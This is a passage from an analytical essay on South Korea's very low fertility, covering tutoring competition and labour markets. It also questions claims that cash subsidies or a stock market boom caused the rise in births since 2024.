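Raising χ from 0 to 0.3 lowers fertility by 29 per cent, but the smaller increase from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts it by more than half. In a model like this, a country could have much lower fertility than another merely because its parents are somewhat more competitive. This supports Douthat's view that South Korea differs from other rich countries in degree. That explanation is only a possibility, however, because the model doesn't measure how competitive parents are in any actual country.

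Private tutoring is also common in Taiwan and Singapore, where fertility is nearly as low as in South Korea. In China, 38 per cent of children had tutoring before the government restricted it. Hannusch and Yum cite a model in which a ban on tutoring raises fertility, but China's TFR has remained at about one. That is weak evidence against the model, because families still compete for the same university places and tutors can go underground, as they did when South Korea banned private tuition in the 1980s.

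South Korea is unusual in that richer families have more children, whereas in many countries they have fewer. Tutoring may be part of the reason, since the poorest fifth of families with teenagers spend about $350 a month on it, as much as they spend on food. In countries where richer people have fewer children, the main obstacle may be lost earnings or time, so measures that help poor South Korean parents may do less there.

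Rigid jobs could lower fertility in many countries. The labour markets of Spain and Japan are split between secure and insecure jobs, much like South Korea's. The size of the effect is uncertain. Hannusch and Yum report a model of Spain in which abolishing split shifts, which have a long break in the middle of the working day, raises fertility by about 6 per cent. At a TFR of 1.2, that is about 0.07 children per woman, a useful gain but much smaller than the gap between Spain's fertility and replacement level.

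Works in Progress describes the legacy of government campaigns against large families as the one cause with little parallel in the West. In Asia, China, Singapore and Taiwan also urged or forced people to have fewer children. If such campaigns have a lasting effect on what people see as a normal family, South Korea is a better guide to those three than to Italy or Finland.

### The rise since 2024

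Commentators have generalised from South Korea's recovery as readily as from its decline. In Caixin Global's *South Korea's Rebounding Birth Rate Proves Cash Subsidies Work* (2026), Liang Jianzhang, the executive chairman of the travel company Trip.com, attributes the rise to payments to parents, especially those that followed the president's declaration of a demographic emergency in June 2024. He recommends that China pay parents too. *South Korea*, an article in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, attributes the rise to a stock market boom that made young people feel able to afford a family, and concludes that Italy must offer its young people financial security.

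Neither event came early enough to start the rise. Births have been higher than a year earlier in every month since July 2024, and children born that month were conceived in the autumn of 2023, months before the declaration. Il Sole 24 Ore describes share prices as tripling in less than eighteen months and cites a report from May 2026, so most of the boom must have come after births began to rise. South Korean share prices also more than doubled between March 2020 and June 2021, yet the TFR kept falling in 2021 and 2022, though the pandemic may have hidden any benefit.

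Either could still have added to the rise later. The payments that began in 2022 and 2023 were early enough to have contributed from the start, and Il Sole 24 Ore cites an analysis in which births follow share prices after nine to twelve months. But if share prices raised births, the effect should be strongest where people own the most shares and homes are most expensive. In the first nine months of 2026, births rose by 17.3 per cent in Seoul and 17.2 per cent in largely rural South Jeolla, according to 김.

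Caixin Global cites a 2025 review of 61 policies in several countries, published in *The Lancet Regional Health*, which found that cash benefits had the largest effect on fertility. Because it compares many policies, the review is a much stronger argument for paying Chinese parents than South Korea's rise in fertility.

The regression formula also applies to rises. If South Korea's TFR rises by 0.18 while the average low-fertility country's falls by 0.05, and the correlation is 0.3, the best guess for the change in another country's TFR is −0.05 + 0.3 × 0.23, or about +0.02, which is practically no change.

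The explanation that fits South Korea best may also be hard to apply to other countries. According to the OECD's *Korea's Unborn Future*, the increase is most likely a temporary after-effect of the pandemic, though shorter working hours and better support for working parents could have begun a lasting change. That after-effect comes mainly from postponed weddings, which should matter much less in Finland or Chile, where many parents never marry.

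But they should matter in Japan and Taiwan, where births outside marriage are just as rare. Yet BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper, reported in February 2026 that South Korea's crude birth rate had risen from 4.7 to 5.0 per 1,000 people in 2025, while births elsewhere in the region were still trending down. Taiwan's rate was 4.6. Either far fewer couples in Japan and Taiwan had postponed weddings they still wanted, or something besides the end of the pandemic raised births in South Korea.
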